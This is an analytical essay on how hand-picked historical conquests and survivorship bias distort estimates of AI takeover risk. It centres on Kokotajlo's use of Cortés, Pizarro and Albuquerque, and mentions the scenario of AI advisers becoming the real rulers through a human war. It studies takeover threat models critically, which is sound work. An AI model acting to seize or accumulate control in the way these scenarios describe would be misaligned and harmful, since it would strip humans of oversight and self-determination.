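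Choosing cases by outcome can also make a real cause look weak. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, illustrate this with invented data in which a one-point rise in the cause goes with a 0.77-point rise in the outcome. When they keep only the cases with an outcome of 120 or more, the slope falls to 0.18. A case with a low score on the cause can reach that cut-off only if something else raised its outcome, so the remaining sample is full of cases that owe much of their outcome to other factors. Collier and Mahoney also report the view of King, Keohane and Verba, in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), that this kind of selection on average makes causes look weaker than they are, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true effect.

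The catalogue of conquests may suffer from survivorship bias. Its author repeatedly stresses that a modest advantage was enough, and infers that a superintelligence's far larger advantage would be more than enough. But the small forces on his list often had help. Pizarro arrived during a civil war, Cortés found allies among the Aztecs' subjects, and a Ming general opened the Great Wall to the Manchus. Small forces without such luck presumably failed more often, and a list of conquests leaves those failures out. A fuller list might show that small advantages are less dangerous than they look and large ones more dangerous. That would weaken several of his examples but strengthen his main point about superintelligence.

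Writers also choose when a story ends. Geddes cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who suggested that inflation could substitute for violence between rival groups, and that the groups would eventually see the contest was futile and bring prices under control. His study of Chile stopped in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33 per cent in 1959 to 5 and then 10 per cent. Geddes extended the figures to 1972 and found no sign that the groups had learned this. The two years of lower inflation were an exception, which she attributes to the policies of a conservative government.

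Both sides in the debate over AI also choose periods of history that suit their arguments. The catalogue's account of India ends with the Company in power instead of with independence in 1947. The argument that cites the condemnation of colonialism starts after most of the conquest was over. Mexico today can illustrate peaceful trade with a stronger neighbour, but Geddes includes the Mexico of 1848, which had lost a war to the United States, in a list of defeated countries that had suffered invasion or a loss of territory.

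### Five cases out of 200

A list of hand-picked cases is weak evidence of how often an outcome occurs. Suppose an advocate needs five examples of destruction from 200 past encounters between strong and weak peoples. If 20 per cent ended that way, he has 40 to choose from, and if 80 per cent did, he has 160. He can find five either way, so readers cannot tell the two rates apart from his list. The list rules out only rates below 2.5 per cent, which would leave fewer than five such cases.

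The same five cases would be highly informative if they had been drawn at random. The chance that all five ended in destruction is about 32 per cent if the true rate is 80 per cent, but only about 1 in 3,850 if it is 20 per cent. The result would therefore favour the higher rate by more than 1,200 to 1. Readers should draw different conclusions from the same accounts of conquest depending on how the cases were selected.

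An opponent who wants five peoples that survived can also find them at either rate, with 160 to choose from at the lower rate and 40 at the higher. If both advocates publish their lists, a reader who studies all ten cases learns only that between 2.5 and 97.5 per cent of the 200 peoples were destroyed.

Longer lists give slightly better evidence. If there were 200 encounters in total, the eight in the catalogue would rule out rates of destruction below 4 per cent. If the rate were low, an advocate would have to look for more than 40 examples before he ran short. A failed search can therefore be better evidence than a successful one. If people who wanted reassuring cases searched everywhere and found only three, survival would start to look rare, provided that survivals and destructions were equally easy to find in the record.

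### What hand-picked cases can support

Geddes considers studies of cases chosen for their outcomes ideal for finding out in detail how something happens, and for suggesting causes that nobody had considered. She objects to treating the cases that suggested a theory as a test of it. Collier and Mahoney likewise note that researchers pick extreme outcomes to look as closely as possible at real instances. Someone who wants to know how revolutions happen has to study some. Collier and Mahoney also cite the political scientist Ronald Rogowski, who suggests that some of the most influential studies in the field broke the rules of case selection and still produced valuable findings.

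Random selection has its own drawbacks when a researcher can study only a few cases. In the imaginary 200 encounters, with a destruction rate of 20 per cent, about a third of random samples of five would include no destruction, leaving nothing to study for someone trying to learn how peoples are destroyed. Researchers also seldom consider a case in isolation. Seawright and Gerring (2008) observe in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* that other cases often play an important part in the background, even when the researcher never analyses them formally. A historian of the Aztecs who also knows about failed invasions can use them to judge what was unusual about Cortés.

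Formally adding those other cases is difficult. Collier and Mahoney warn that attempts to check a study against more cases can stall over disagreements about what the study was meant to explain and what it should be compared with. The dispute over whether Ming China was a weak party would be one such disagreement.

Hand-picked cases are enough to support some arguments about AI. Yampolskiy's squirrel analogy supports a claim about mechanism, that a less intelligent party may be unable to foresee how a more intelligent one could harm it. The person who cites India's restraint toward the Sentinelese mostly claims only that it is possible for an aligned superintelligence to think about humanity in the same way. He goes further when he attributes that restraint to the values of modern society as a whole, because this implies that other peoples could expect the same treatment.

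Jones's prediction that a superintelligence would spare humanity depends on the frequency claim that powerful parties generally spare weak ones, which a sample of today's survivors cannot establish. The argument from condemned colonialism also depends on a frequency claim, because it is about whether disempowerment is unlikely, and it requires the recent trend to continue. Yudkowsky and Soares make a frequency claim about surprise, but dropping the word "usually" from it would barely weaken their prediction that a superintelligence would kill everyone. That prediction rests mainly on arguments about what the superintelligence would want and how little control its makers would have.

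The catalogue has enough sound cases to show that a kind of failure has happened more than once, since that takes only a few. But it also says that stronger newcomers "typically" remake their surroundings to suit themselves and that history "often" shows the weaker party losing all control over its future. Its eight conquests were chosen for the harm they did, so they cannot show how often either outcome occurs.

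Readers cannot get the odds of disaster from either side's list of cases, but this matters only if their decisions depend on those odds. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity and is less sure that it would choose to, but thinks people should not build one whether the chance of disaster is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. For someone with that view, knowing that disaster is a serious possibility may be enough.

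The catalogue's best contribution is probably the mechanism its author proposes at the end. He argues that the losing side repeatedly let a more capable force inside its defences, gave it control of something vital, and trusted rules or common interests to restrain it. Aztec nobles, for example, invited Cortés into their capital. His list cannot test this idea because it includes no people who kept the newcomers out, as the Sentinelese have for as long as they could. Comparing the Sentinelese with peoples who let outsiders in would test the mechanism better than adding a ninth conquest to the list.

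## Were Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque typical?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, is one of the few writers who directly answer the charge of cherry-picking. His 2020 essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, covers Hernán Cortés's conquest of the Aztec empire, Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo was arguing against the view that an AI could take over only if it had god-like technology or more power than the rest of the world combined. He says he is not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail, and that they prove nothing about AI, even if they are suggestive.

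### Three small forces

Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He recruited peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. The inhabitants rebelled in 1520, and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. Cortés came back the next year with a much larger army and took the city.

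Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic. He told the emperor Atahualpa that he came in peace, ambushed him at their meeting, gave orders through him for some months and then killed him. The Spaniards then ruled through puppets. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a revolt that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital.

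In 1506, Albuquerque helped the Portuguese king plan a campaign to capture the Indian Ocean's strategic ports and shut everyone else out of its trade. According to Kokotajlo, Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, although his enemies had more cannons than he did in several battles.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500 at the landing, 1,000 at the final assault | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
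| Opponent | An empire of several million people | A larger empire | Port cities and the states behind them |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors | Some Inca generals | Parties to local conflicts |
| Epidemic | Smallpox, during the war | Under way when he arrived | None |
| Time taken | Two years to take the capital | Forty years to complete control | Seven years |

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can "occasionally" conquer large parts of the world quickly. It can do so with a tiny share of the world's resources, only somewhat better technology and cunning, and little knowledge of the place it is invading. It can even do so while divided, as when Cortés had to defeat a Spanish army that had come to arrest him.

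The phrase "small force" only partly fits the conquest of Tenochtitlan. Cortés started the war with a few hundred Europeans, but by the final assault his army was roughly as large as the defending army of 80,000 to 300,000. Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of his side, and native allies made up the rest. Kokotajlo accepts this. Because the conquests depended so much on diplomacy, he suggests that an AI takeover might look like a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers that end up as the real rulers.

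### One cause or three cases

Kokotajlo's first defence is that three such successes are too many for coincidence. History has many great conquerors, and any one might have been gifted or lucky. But these three came from the same small region within a few decades and attacked three separate powers, and dozens of lesser conquerors followed them. He infers that they shared some advantage.

This is a good argument against luck, but it also means that there are fewer independent cases. Suppose that a small expedition against an empire normally has a 1 in 10 chance of success, and that one period in ten has special conditions that raise the chance to 9 in 10. Three expeditions would all succeed 0.1 per cent of the time in a normal period and 73 per cent of the time in a special one. Three successes in a row are therefore strong evidence that the period was special. But we can learn almost nothing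 from them about how often special periods occur, and a fourth success from the same decades would add little.

Kokotajlo's own explanation suggests that the conquests shared a cause. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks they would have lacked the necessary experience of invading unfamiliar societies. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century. Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés, since he also began by seizing the emperor. If so, his conquest is closer to a repetition of Cortés's than to a separate case.

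Albuquerque's case is more independent. He served a different crown, fought different enemies and made his plan thirteen years before Cortés landed. But he resembles the other two least, because he wanted to hold ports rather than rule empires. Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that successful military campaigns are common in history and that capturing a series of trading ports is not remarkable enough to reveal much about AI. Kokotajlo replied that one of the ports, Malacca, was a city-state with far more people and a much larger army than Albuquerque had.

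A common cause behind the three conquests would help answer Kokotajlo's question about what gave the conquerors their advantage. It would also make the conquests less useful for estimating how often small forces win, because they would be closer to one observation, the Iberian expansion of the early sixteenth century, than to three.

### The expeditions that failed

The second defence is that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". Kokotajlo points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed.

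Spanish expeditions to North America suggest that Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque were not typical. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez set out for the western shore of the Gulf of Mexico, but his pilot went badly off course and the ships landed just south of Tampa Bay. According to The American Scholar's *A Long Walk in the New World*, 300 men went ashore, nearly twice as many as Pizarro had. They expected to meet their ships at a river that was in fact 1,500 miles away by land. They lost 50 men on the march up Florida and then built rafts to escape. The ships searched for them for a year without success. Four survivors reached Spanish territory after nearly eight years.

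Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539. Macmillan's *Spanish Adventurers Head North*, a textbook chapter, describes a battle against a chief named Tuskaloosa in which the Spaniards claimed victory but lost many men and horses and most of their equipment. De Soto then led the survivors away from his supply ships because he feared news of the disaster would reach Spain. Francisco de Coronado looked for golden cities farther west between 1540 and 1542, but he found no new source of wealth either.

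More failures followed. *The Western Invasion*, a history of early Spanish expeditions to the continent, reports that the Timucua people destroyed a mission in 1549 and killed the priest who led it. They were still angry about what Narváez and de Soto had done. A colonising expedition in the late 1550s failed largely because a hurricane sank most of its ships, and three more attempts between 1560 and 1563 also failed. Philip II then stopped all efforts to settle Florida.

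Not all of these are fair comparisons. A priest founding a mission was not trying to conquer an empire, and a failure caused by a hurricane is little evidence about the balance of power. Among the armed expeditions in search of rich new lands, Cortés and Pizarro succeeded, while Narváez, de Soto and Coronado failed. Two out of five is still a high success rate for such small forces, but these are the best-known expeditions, and a complete list might give a very different figure.

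Kokotajlo could reply that none of the three failures involved an empire. A historian can judge size and political organisation without knowing who won, so this is a legitimate way to narrow the class. It leaves two cases in the Americas, both successes. It also changes the lesson, because the successes may have depended on the kind of society the Spaniards attacked. An empire has a ruler to kidnap, a capital to capture and subjects who may want revenge. Florida offered none of these on the same scale. One participant in the debate over the essay made the same point about the Maya, who were more fragmented than the Aztecs and gave the Spaniards far more trouble.

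The remark about the Indian Ocean depends on what counts as an attempt. If the campaign for the whole ocean counts as one attempt, the Portuguese made one and, on Kokotajlo's account, succeeded. If each assault on a port counts, they made many, and we would need to know how many failed.

Failures may also look scarce because commanders choose targets they expect to beat. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008), in *Arms and the Asian*, note that the Portuguese in India "never tired of pointing out" that Asia was not like America, because their Asian opponents had firearms and steel swords. They judge that 168 men with 67 horses could not have destroyed the Mughal empire as Pizarro's company brought down the Incas. As far as the record discussed here shows, nobody tried. Hopeless attacks that no one launched do not appear among the failures, so the share of attempts that succeeded overstates how easily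 a small force could have conquered a state picked at random.

Spanish expeditions that failed could also do great harm to the people they attacked. According to Macmillan, the expeditions of 1528 to 1542 devastated local populations. De Soto's expedition should count as a failure if the question is whether small forces can take over, but probably as a disaster if the question is how weaker peoples fare.

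### The successful prediction

Kokotajlo had not heard of Albuquerque on the morning he began writing. He wanted a third example, predicted from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be similar stories from around the same time, and went looking. He offers this as evidence that he did not pick his cases to fit his argument.

The prediction deserves some credit because it could have failed. If Cortés and Pizarro had been flukes, there would probably have been no third case among their contemporaries. But Kokotajlo was looking for a success, and such a search will usually find one if there were enough attempts. Suppose that Iberian commanders led 20 comparable expeditions. If each had a 1 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 18 per cent. At 10 per cent it would be 88 per cent, and at 60 per cent it would be almost 100 per cent. Finding Albuquerque is therefore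 evidence against the idea that such victories were extremely unlikely, but it hardly helps to decide whether one expedition in ten succeeded or six in ten.

One contributor to the debate over the essay tested its theory on Japan, which faced a much stronger United States when Commodore Perry arrived in the 1850s but kept its independence and modernised. This was a better test than a third conquest would have been, because the theory had to account for an encounter that ended differently. If inexperience doomed the Aztecs and Incas, Japan should have been better informed, and it was, since the Dutch had warned its government that Perry was coming. The contributor also predicted that Japan's ruler would have stayed well away from the visitors, then looked it up and found that he had. Japan is still one chosen case, though, and the contributor thought that Japanese unity or American restraint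 might explain more than experience did.

### How much disease explains

Barnett's main objection was that Kokotajlo had mentioned smallpox only in passing. He argued that the Aztec and Inca empires fell mainly because of Old World diseases, to which Native Americans had no immunity. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war, and it wrecked the Aztec army's chain of command. Barnett also noted that many African states were no better armed than the Aztecs and Incas, but Europeans conquered most of them only in the late nineteenth century. He thought the difference was that Africans had immunity.

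Kokotajlo answered that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He also argued that if an epidemic killed 90 per cent of a population and cut its strength by the same proportion, a force that had seemed able to conquer a region 10,000 times its size would still have conquered one 1,000 times its size, which is nearly as surprising. Barnett objected that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people also loses its commanders and its ability to organise, so its strength falls by far more than 90 per cent.

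Historians could investigate the quantity in dispute, and another participant suggested surveying societies that had suffered such losses. Kokotajlo proposed the Black Death as a comparison. He predicted that small bands of outsiders had rarely seized European kingdoms in its aftermath, and said that many such cases would be good evidence for Barnett. Neither carried out the survey. Kokotajlo also doubted the 90 per cent figure, because he recalled that deaths at the time of the conquests were nearer half the population. Smallpox seems to have reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured their emperor and found allies.

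In response to the criticism, Kokotajlo added a caveat to the essay: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He later read what he called "three giant history books" and took the caveat back. One of the books he named was *1493* by Charles Mann, which Barnett had cited for the opposite view. Kokotajlo's return to his original opinion after this reading is weak evidence about who was right.

Historians disagree about how much weapons, disease and allies each mattered. Jason Sharman, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, credits local alliances and disease and denies that superior military technology won the Americas, according to New York Journal of Books' review of *Empires of the Weak*. Subrahmanyam and Parker stress weapons, arguing that the contest was "a deeply unequal one" because the Aztecs and Incas had never met efficient cannon, handguns or steel weapons. A military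 historian whom one participant quoted considers the result overdetermined, since any one of disease, steel, horses, ships or disciplined formations would have given almost any Old World farming society an overwhelming advantage.

If that historian is right, the Spaniards would probably have conquered Mexico and Peru without the help of disease, as Kokotajlo argues. But their advantage would also have been enormous, which undermines his more important claim that a modest advantage can be enough. The same historian describes Portuguese warships as practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean, so even Albuquerque may have had a huge lead in the kind of fighting that mattered most to him. The three cases would still show that a few men can defeat many, but not that they can do so with only a slight advantage.

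### Europeans as the weaker party

Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak* (2019) disputes the theory that constant warfare at home gave Europeans better weapons and armies, with which they conquered the world. He argues that they conquered little outside the Americas until well into the eighteenth century. Elsewhere they held at best some coastal ports, often only because the local ruler allowed it, according to the summary of his position in RealClearHistory's *Historically Speaking, Did the West Really Win?* (2019). Hare's review, also titled *Empires of the Weak*, quotes Sharman's description of expansion as "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination".

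His earlier article *Myths of military revolution* explains that the large drilled armies of European warfare cannot account for European expansion overseas, because the expeditions did not include them. Before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. They did dominate the sea, but according to London Review Bookshop's summary of *Empires of the Weak*, they did so by default, because the major land powers were largely indifferent to war and trade at sea.

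If the large Asian states cared little about who held the ports, Albuquerque took places they were not trying very hard to keep. A participant in the debate over Kokotajlo's essay asked whether those states had ever committed their full strength to recovering the ports. If they had not, Albuquerque may have provoked a much stronger enemy without defeating it.

Sharman's account also reverses the roles in many encounters. A few Portuguese or English merchants who needed a Mughal governor's permission to trade were weaker than the empire that tolerated them. A list of strong–weak encounters that always put Europeans on the strong side would misclassify such cases. The empire's tolerance is less reassuring than it might look, because in India the merchants eventually took over.

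Sharman's critics think this is the weakest part of his argument. The historian Jürgen Osterhammel (2020), reviewing *Empires of the Weak*, says that almost no specialist would now dispute its core claim that Europeans seldom won before 1800 and often adapted to the powers they found. But he thinks the small size of European forces in Mexico and India matters less than the stable colonial rule Europeans eventually established there. Sharman regards the nineteenth century as a passing episode that gets too much weight because it is recent, and Osterhammel scornfully replies that he should try telling that to people in the Global South.

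StrategyPage likewise complains that Sharman does not adequately explain how the British acquired a large territorial empire in India in the eighteenth century. Another reviewer offers part of an explanation. The East India Company could tax Bengal once it gained control there, and by the 1790s it had more revenue than any other power in India. That money and British command of the sea helped it defeat and annex the state of Mysore. The same reviewer thinks Sharman generally underrates European finance and naval power.

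These criticisms leave his comparison between regions mostly intact. Nobody quoted here claims that Europeans before 1750 overthrew Asian empires as Cortés and Pizarro had overthrown American ones. The critics are concerned with what came next. European conquest outside the Americas looks rare in a count that stops in 1750 but normal in one that runs to 1914. Subrahmanyam and Parker suggest that the rate changed because competition among the European powers drove further military and naval innovation, mostly after 1650, until they could expand even against the most advanced Asian states. The capability gap had widened, so the later conquests belong with encounters in which one side was far stronger, and they do little to support the claim that a slight advantage is enough.

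RealClearHistory notes that control took decades even in the Americas. Kokotajlo replied to a similar objection that the important date is when the conquered people lose any realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the invaders take another century to govern the whole country. That is a sensible measure for thinking about AI, but it is hard to apply. The Incas may have kept a realistic chance for years after Pizarro seized Atahualpa, since Manco Inca's revolt came close to succeeding.

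### Occasional and reliable conquest

Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque were not typical of the European expeditions of their century. Most ventures into North America failed, including Narváez's, and in Asia and Africa Europeans more often asked permission than gave orders. This does not refute Kokotajlo's claim, which is only that such takeovers happen "occasionally". His opponents held that a force needs more power than everyone else combined before it can take over. One sound counterexample, such as the fall of Tenochtitlan, is enough to refute that rule, however many other expeditions failed.

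Kokotajlo did not always keep to that modest wording. While defending the essay, he wrote that a small group can sometimes "reliably" take over a large region, and elsewhere that a tiny group can have "a good shot" at it. These claims are about how often such attempts succeed, so supporting them would require a list of the small expeditions that set out, including those that, like de Soto's, had reason to hide how badly they were doing.

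## Why peoples that vanished are missing from the record

De Soto failed to keep his losses secret, so historians can count his expedition among the failures. But a people that died out may have left nobody to describe what happened to it. Historians then have to rely on accounts from neighbours and enemies, and on archaeological remains. If none of these preserves a trace of the people, historians can't count it as a case.

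### How a people drops out

In *Silencing the Past*, a study of how power shapes the writing of history, Trouillot (1995) names four points at which an event can drop out of the record. An event is lost if nobody creates a source, nobody archives it, no historian retrieves it for a narrative, or later generations don't think the narrative matters. He calls an omission at any of these points a silence. The points overlap in practice, but he separates them because different kinds of omission need different remedies.

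A people without writing enters the written record only if outsiders write about it, and disease can arrive before they do. In Barnett's account of Peru, smallpox killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived. The Spaniards could learn this because many Incas survived to tell them. If the same epidemic had killed everyone in a small, isolated community, nobody would have known to ask about it.

Writing preserves a people's history only if the documents survive. Medieval Europe had plenty of scribes, who wrote down tales of King Arthur and other heroes, but many of these stories have been lost. Fires destroyed some libraries, and people cut up old parchment to make boxes, tailors' measures and strips to reinforce book spines. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022) shows a fragment that somebody had used to stiffen a bishop's mitre. A people whose conquerors burned its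 books on purpose would presumably lose more.

Records can leave people out without anyone intending it. Owners and overseers of Caribbean slave plantations often put off registering a baby who seemed unlikely to live, since they could add the child later if it survived. They did this because it made the books easier to keep, not to hide the births, which affected their future supply of labour. An infant mortality rate calculated from those books would be too low, because children who died early were the most likely to be missing.

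When outsiders do write, theirs may be the only account. Trouillot discusses Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci, an African-born slave who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution, the uprising of 1791 to 1804 that ended slavery and French rule. No portrait of him is known, and he first appears in writing because a French official, captured by the rebels, spent one night in his camp and described him as "a very bad lot". In 1802 he fought the French so effectively that they lost 400 men in one day's offensive. He later refused to serve under Henry Christophe, a general who had temporarily joined the French, and Christophe's soldiers killed him at a meeting.

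The French commander's archive contains one entry on Sans Souci, eleven on Christophe, who later became king, and more than fifty on a minor French general named Fressinet. The French lost this war, and Trouillot concludes that the outcome of a conflict does not determine in any simple way who enters the record. A group's chances of being recorded depend heavily on who was writing nearby and who kept the papers.

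Historians then use only some of what the archives hold. Sans Souci's rank and his early part in the uprising had been in print since the late eighteenth century, but most writers mentioned him without his rank, his origins or even his first name. His story became a subject in its own right only in the 1980s. Western historians also neglected the revolution as a whole, although the weaker side won it. Trouillot argues that this was partly because people at the time had found a successful slave revolution unthinkable.

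Sans Souci was one man, and many people wrote about the war in which he died. His case is useful because Trouillot could compare what the sources contained with what historians took from them. Nobody can make that comparison for a people that left no sources.

The last losses occur when social scientists turn histories into data. They usually take their facts from historians' books rather than from archives, then code them by sorting each case into categories such as "conquered" or "independent". In *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, Lustick (1996) complains that hardly anyone had considered how these researchers should choose the books. Historians disagree about most subjects, and their assumptions affect what they treat as important. Researchers are more easily convinced by accounts that fit the theory they are testing, so they can select evidence in its favour without noticing.

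According to Trouillot, Haitian historians writing about their country's war of independence usually emphasise their ancestors' courage, while foreign historians, especially white ones, emphasise the yellow fever that weakened the French. A researcher who read only the foreign histories might code the war as an invasion defeated by disease, while one who read only the Haitian histories might code it as successful resistance. The resulting datasets would support different mechanism claims about when a weaker party can win.

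Lustick recommends studying how historians' accounts disagree instead of treating one account as the past itself. This also gives the researcher several observations of a single event. But it works only when several accounts exist. If a people is known only from one hostile report, there is nothing to compare the report with, and if no historian has written about a people, it will not appear in the dataset.

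### The size of the distortion

The effect of these losses on a count is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of weaker parties that survive, s the chance that a surviving party enters the record, and v the chance that a vanished one does. The share of survivors among the recorded cases is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)v).

In the hypothetical set of a hundred encounters, p = 0.4, s = 0.9 and v = 0.3, so the formula gives 0.36 / 0.54. Survivors therefore make up 67 per cent of the recorded peoples but only 40 per cent of all the peoples in the set.

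The same calculation is simpler in odds. The true odds of survival are 2 to 3. Uneven recording multiplies them by s/v, which is 3 here, giving 2 to 1. Only this ratio matters, so if both recording chances were a tenth as large, historians would have far fewer cases but reach the same wrong answer.

In principle, a historian who knew the ratio could calculate the true survival share from the recorded one. The table shows the true share for different ratios when 67 per cent of the recorded peoples survived.

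| Ratio s/v | True share that survived |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 10 | 17% |

The recorded cases are therefore compatible with almost any survival rate. The ratio cannot be estimated from these cases, because v depends on how many vanished peoples left no trace. If v is zero, every people in the sample is a survivor, whatever the true rate. Jones's sample of countries that exist today comes close to this extreme.

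### When the bias runs the other way

Encounters that local people survived can also leave few records. A ship's crew that traded for fresh water and sailed on might have given the islanders one line in a log. A commander whom the local people drove away had little reason to publicise the defeat. Writers have retold the fall of Tenochtitlan for five centuries, but they don't retell landings where little happened.

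A second invented hundred has three outcomes instead of two.

| Outcome for the weaker party | Encounters | Chance of a record | Recorded cases | Share of recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 20% |
| Subjected but surviving | 30 | 0.9 | 27 | 61% |
| Left alone, or drove the newcomers off | 40 | 0.2 | 8 | 18% |

The weaker party was destroyed in 20 per cent of the 44 recorded encounters, compared with 30 per cent of all encounters. It was destroyed or subjected in 82 per cent of the recorded encounters, compared with only 60 per cent of all encounters. Someone relying on the record would therefore overestimate weaker peoples' chances of surviving and underestimate their chances of staying independent.

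An outcome is overrepresented in the record if its chance of leaving one is above the average for all encounters, which is 44 per cent here. The direction of the error therefore depends on numbers that nobody can work out by reasoning alone. If destroyed peoples had a 60 per cent chance of leaving a record, perhaps because massacres attracted witnesses and protests, destruction would make up 34 per cent of recorded cases and would look more common than it was. With the other figures unchanged, the error changes direction when destroyed peoples' chance of leaving a record passes 50 per cent.

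Survivorship bias alone does not show that history was worse for weak peoples than it looks. To test this, someone has to take a region with an independent list of its peoples, count how many had each outcome, and see which of them historians write about. A few regions have good enough records for this.

### Recorded cases and cited cases

Writers who argue about AI cite only a small selection of the encounters in the archives. Suppose they cite two thirds of the recorded destructions, a third of the recorded subjections, and one in eight of the recorded cases in which the weaker party was left alone or won. Of the 44 recorded encounters, they would cite 6 destructions, 9 subjections and 1 encounter of the last kind, so destruction would make up 38 per cent of the cited cases. People who read only the debate about AI would overestimate how often weak peoples were destroyed, while people who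 read the whole archive would underestimate it.

Reading more can correct a bias in citation, but it cannot recover a people that left no record. Ethiopia's victory at Adwa is a case of citation bias, since it is well documented and is missing from the catalogue of conquests only because the author did not choose it.

Trouillot thinks that people who are wholly lost to knowledge matter less to the practice of history than people who appear in the sources but are ignored. This makes sense for historians, who can do something about neglected sources. But the wholly lost matter more when estimating how often weak peoples were destroyed, because their absence causes the error that is hardest to fix. Trouillot also warns that new kinds of sources, though necessary, will not produce a fair history on their own, since the people who made them also left things out.

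### Estimating what is missing

The best remedy is a list made before the losses occurred. For medieval books, historians use library catalogues and check how many of the listed volumes still exist. For the Holy Roman Empire, they find that about 7 per cent of ordinary manuscripts survive, compared with about 20 per cent of luxury ones. Kestemont and colleagues point out that the catalogues are few, come from well-protected collections, and often leave out cheap books.

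An early census, tax roll or mission register could do the same for peoples. A researcher would trace what became of every group on the list. However, officials could list only the groups they had reached, and an epidemic might have reached some of the others first. Trouillot cites the linguist Émile Benveniste's observation that a census taker is always a censor, because counting heads means deciding what to leave out.

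Archaeologists can discover peoples that nobody wrote about. Bodies and buildings also limit what later writers can plausibly claim. But archaeologists cannot always tell from an abandoned village whether its inhabitants died, moved away or joined their neighbours, and a style of pottery may not mark the boundary between two peoples. Groups that moved often and built with perishable materials leave less to find, so archaeological surveys also have a survivorship bias.

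Place names can outlast the people who coined them, but their meaning is easily lost. Colonel Sans Souci may have taken his name from a district. About ten years after killing him, Christophe built a palace called Sans Souci, and the name spread to the surrounding town. Frederick the Great of Prussia had given his palace the same name decades earlier. Guides at the Haitian ruins explain that the words mean "carefree", but few mention the colonel. A visitor could trace the name to the phrase, the Prussian palace or the murdered colonel.

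Where no earlier list exists, statistics may help. An ecologist who has seen many species only once has probably missed others, whereas one who has seen every species dozens of times has probably missed few. The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, turns this idea into a number. Suppose a survey of n sightings includes f₁ species seen exactly once and f₂ seen exactly twice. The number of species it missed is then at least about

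(1 − 1/n) × f₁² / (2f₂).

Kestemont and colleagues applied the formula to medieval heroic and chivalric stories in six languages, treating each work as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. They counted 3,648 manuscripts of 799 works. Of these, 326 survive in one manuscript and 143 in two, which implies roughly 370 lost works. They conclude that about 68 per cent of the works survive, give or take about five percentage points. An extension of the method suggests that only 9 per cent of the manuscripts survive. That is close to the 7 per cent from library catalogues, which is reassuring because the two figures come from different kinds of evidence. In *Modeling the Invisible*, Macedo has since applied the formula to chivalric works in Castilian, Portuguese and Catalan.

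Survival varied between languages, from 39 per cent of English works to 81 per cent of Irish ones. Kestemont and colleagues attribute some of this variation to how evenly the manuscripts were spread over the works. French literature was large, but many of its works existed in only a few copies and could easily be lost. Something similar may be true of peoples. Many chroniclers described the Aztec and Inca empires, so historians would still know of them if most of those accounts had disappeared. If only one traveller described a small people, knowledge of them depends on one document. If so, the record overrepresents encounters with empires, which may be the kind that a small force could win by kidnapping the ruler.

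A historian could apply the method to peoples by treating each mention in a traveller's report as a sighting. Suppose the reports for some region name 60 peoples, 20 of them once and 10 twice. Ignoring the small correction for n, the estimate is 20² / (2 × 10), or 20 missing peoples.

The estimator assumes that the sightings are independent, that the observer has classified each one correctly, and that enough species turn up once or twice. Travellers' reports could easily violate these assumptions. If a later chronicler copied five of the single mentions, 15 peoples would appear once and 15 twice, and the estimate would fall to about 8. If travellers used two different names for five of the peoples they mentioned twice, those five would look like ten peoples mentioned once each, and the estimate would rise to 90. Five mistakes of either kind would make the estimate useless, and historians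 of a poorly documented region would have trouble detecting them.

The method also cannot count peoples that no traveller could have met. Kestemont and colleagues face the same limit with stories that people told but never wrote down, and they exclude those stories. An estimate based on travellers' reports might allow for peoples that the travellers overlooked, but not for those that an epidemic had wiped out before the travellers arrived.

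Knowing how many peoples are missing from the record would not tell us what happened to them. In the example with three outcomes, 56 of the 100 encounters left no record. The weaker party was destroyed in 21 of those, subjected in 3, and left alone or victorious in 32. A statistician who correctly estimated that 56 cases were missing could not tell from that number alone whether adding them would make history look better or worse for the weaker party.

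### When no observers are left

People sometimes confuse the loss of records with the effect that Freitas-Groff noted for asteroids, that nobody would be left to study one that had exterminated humanity. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes people underestimate the risk from asteroids, enormous volcanic eruptions and other natural catastrophes. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has a probability P of occurring in some period, and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. Among the possible histories that leave someone alive to look back, the share that include the catastrophe is

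PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If the probability of a catastrophe, P, is a half, and the chance that a history containing one leaves an observer, Q, is a tenth, then 1 in 11 of the histories with observers contains a catastrophe. The real probability is therefore 5.5 times what the survivors would estimate from their past. The algebra is the same as in the recording formula, with Q as the chance of leaving an observer for histories that contain a catastrophe and 1 for quiet ones.

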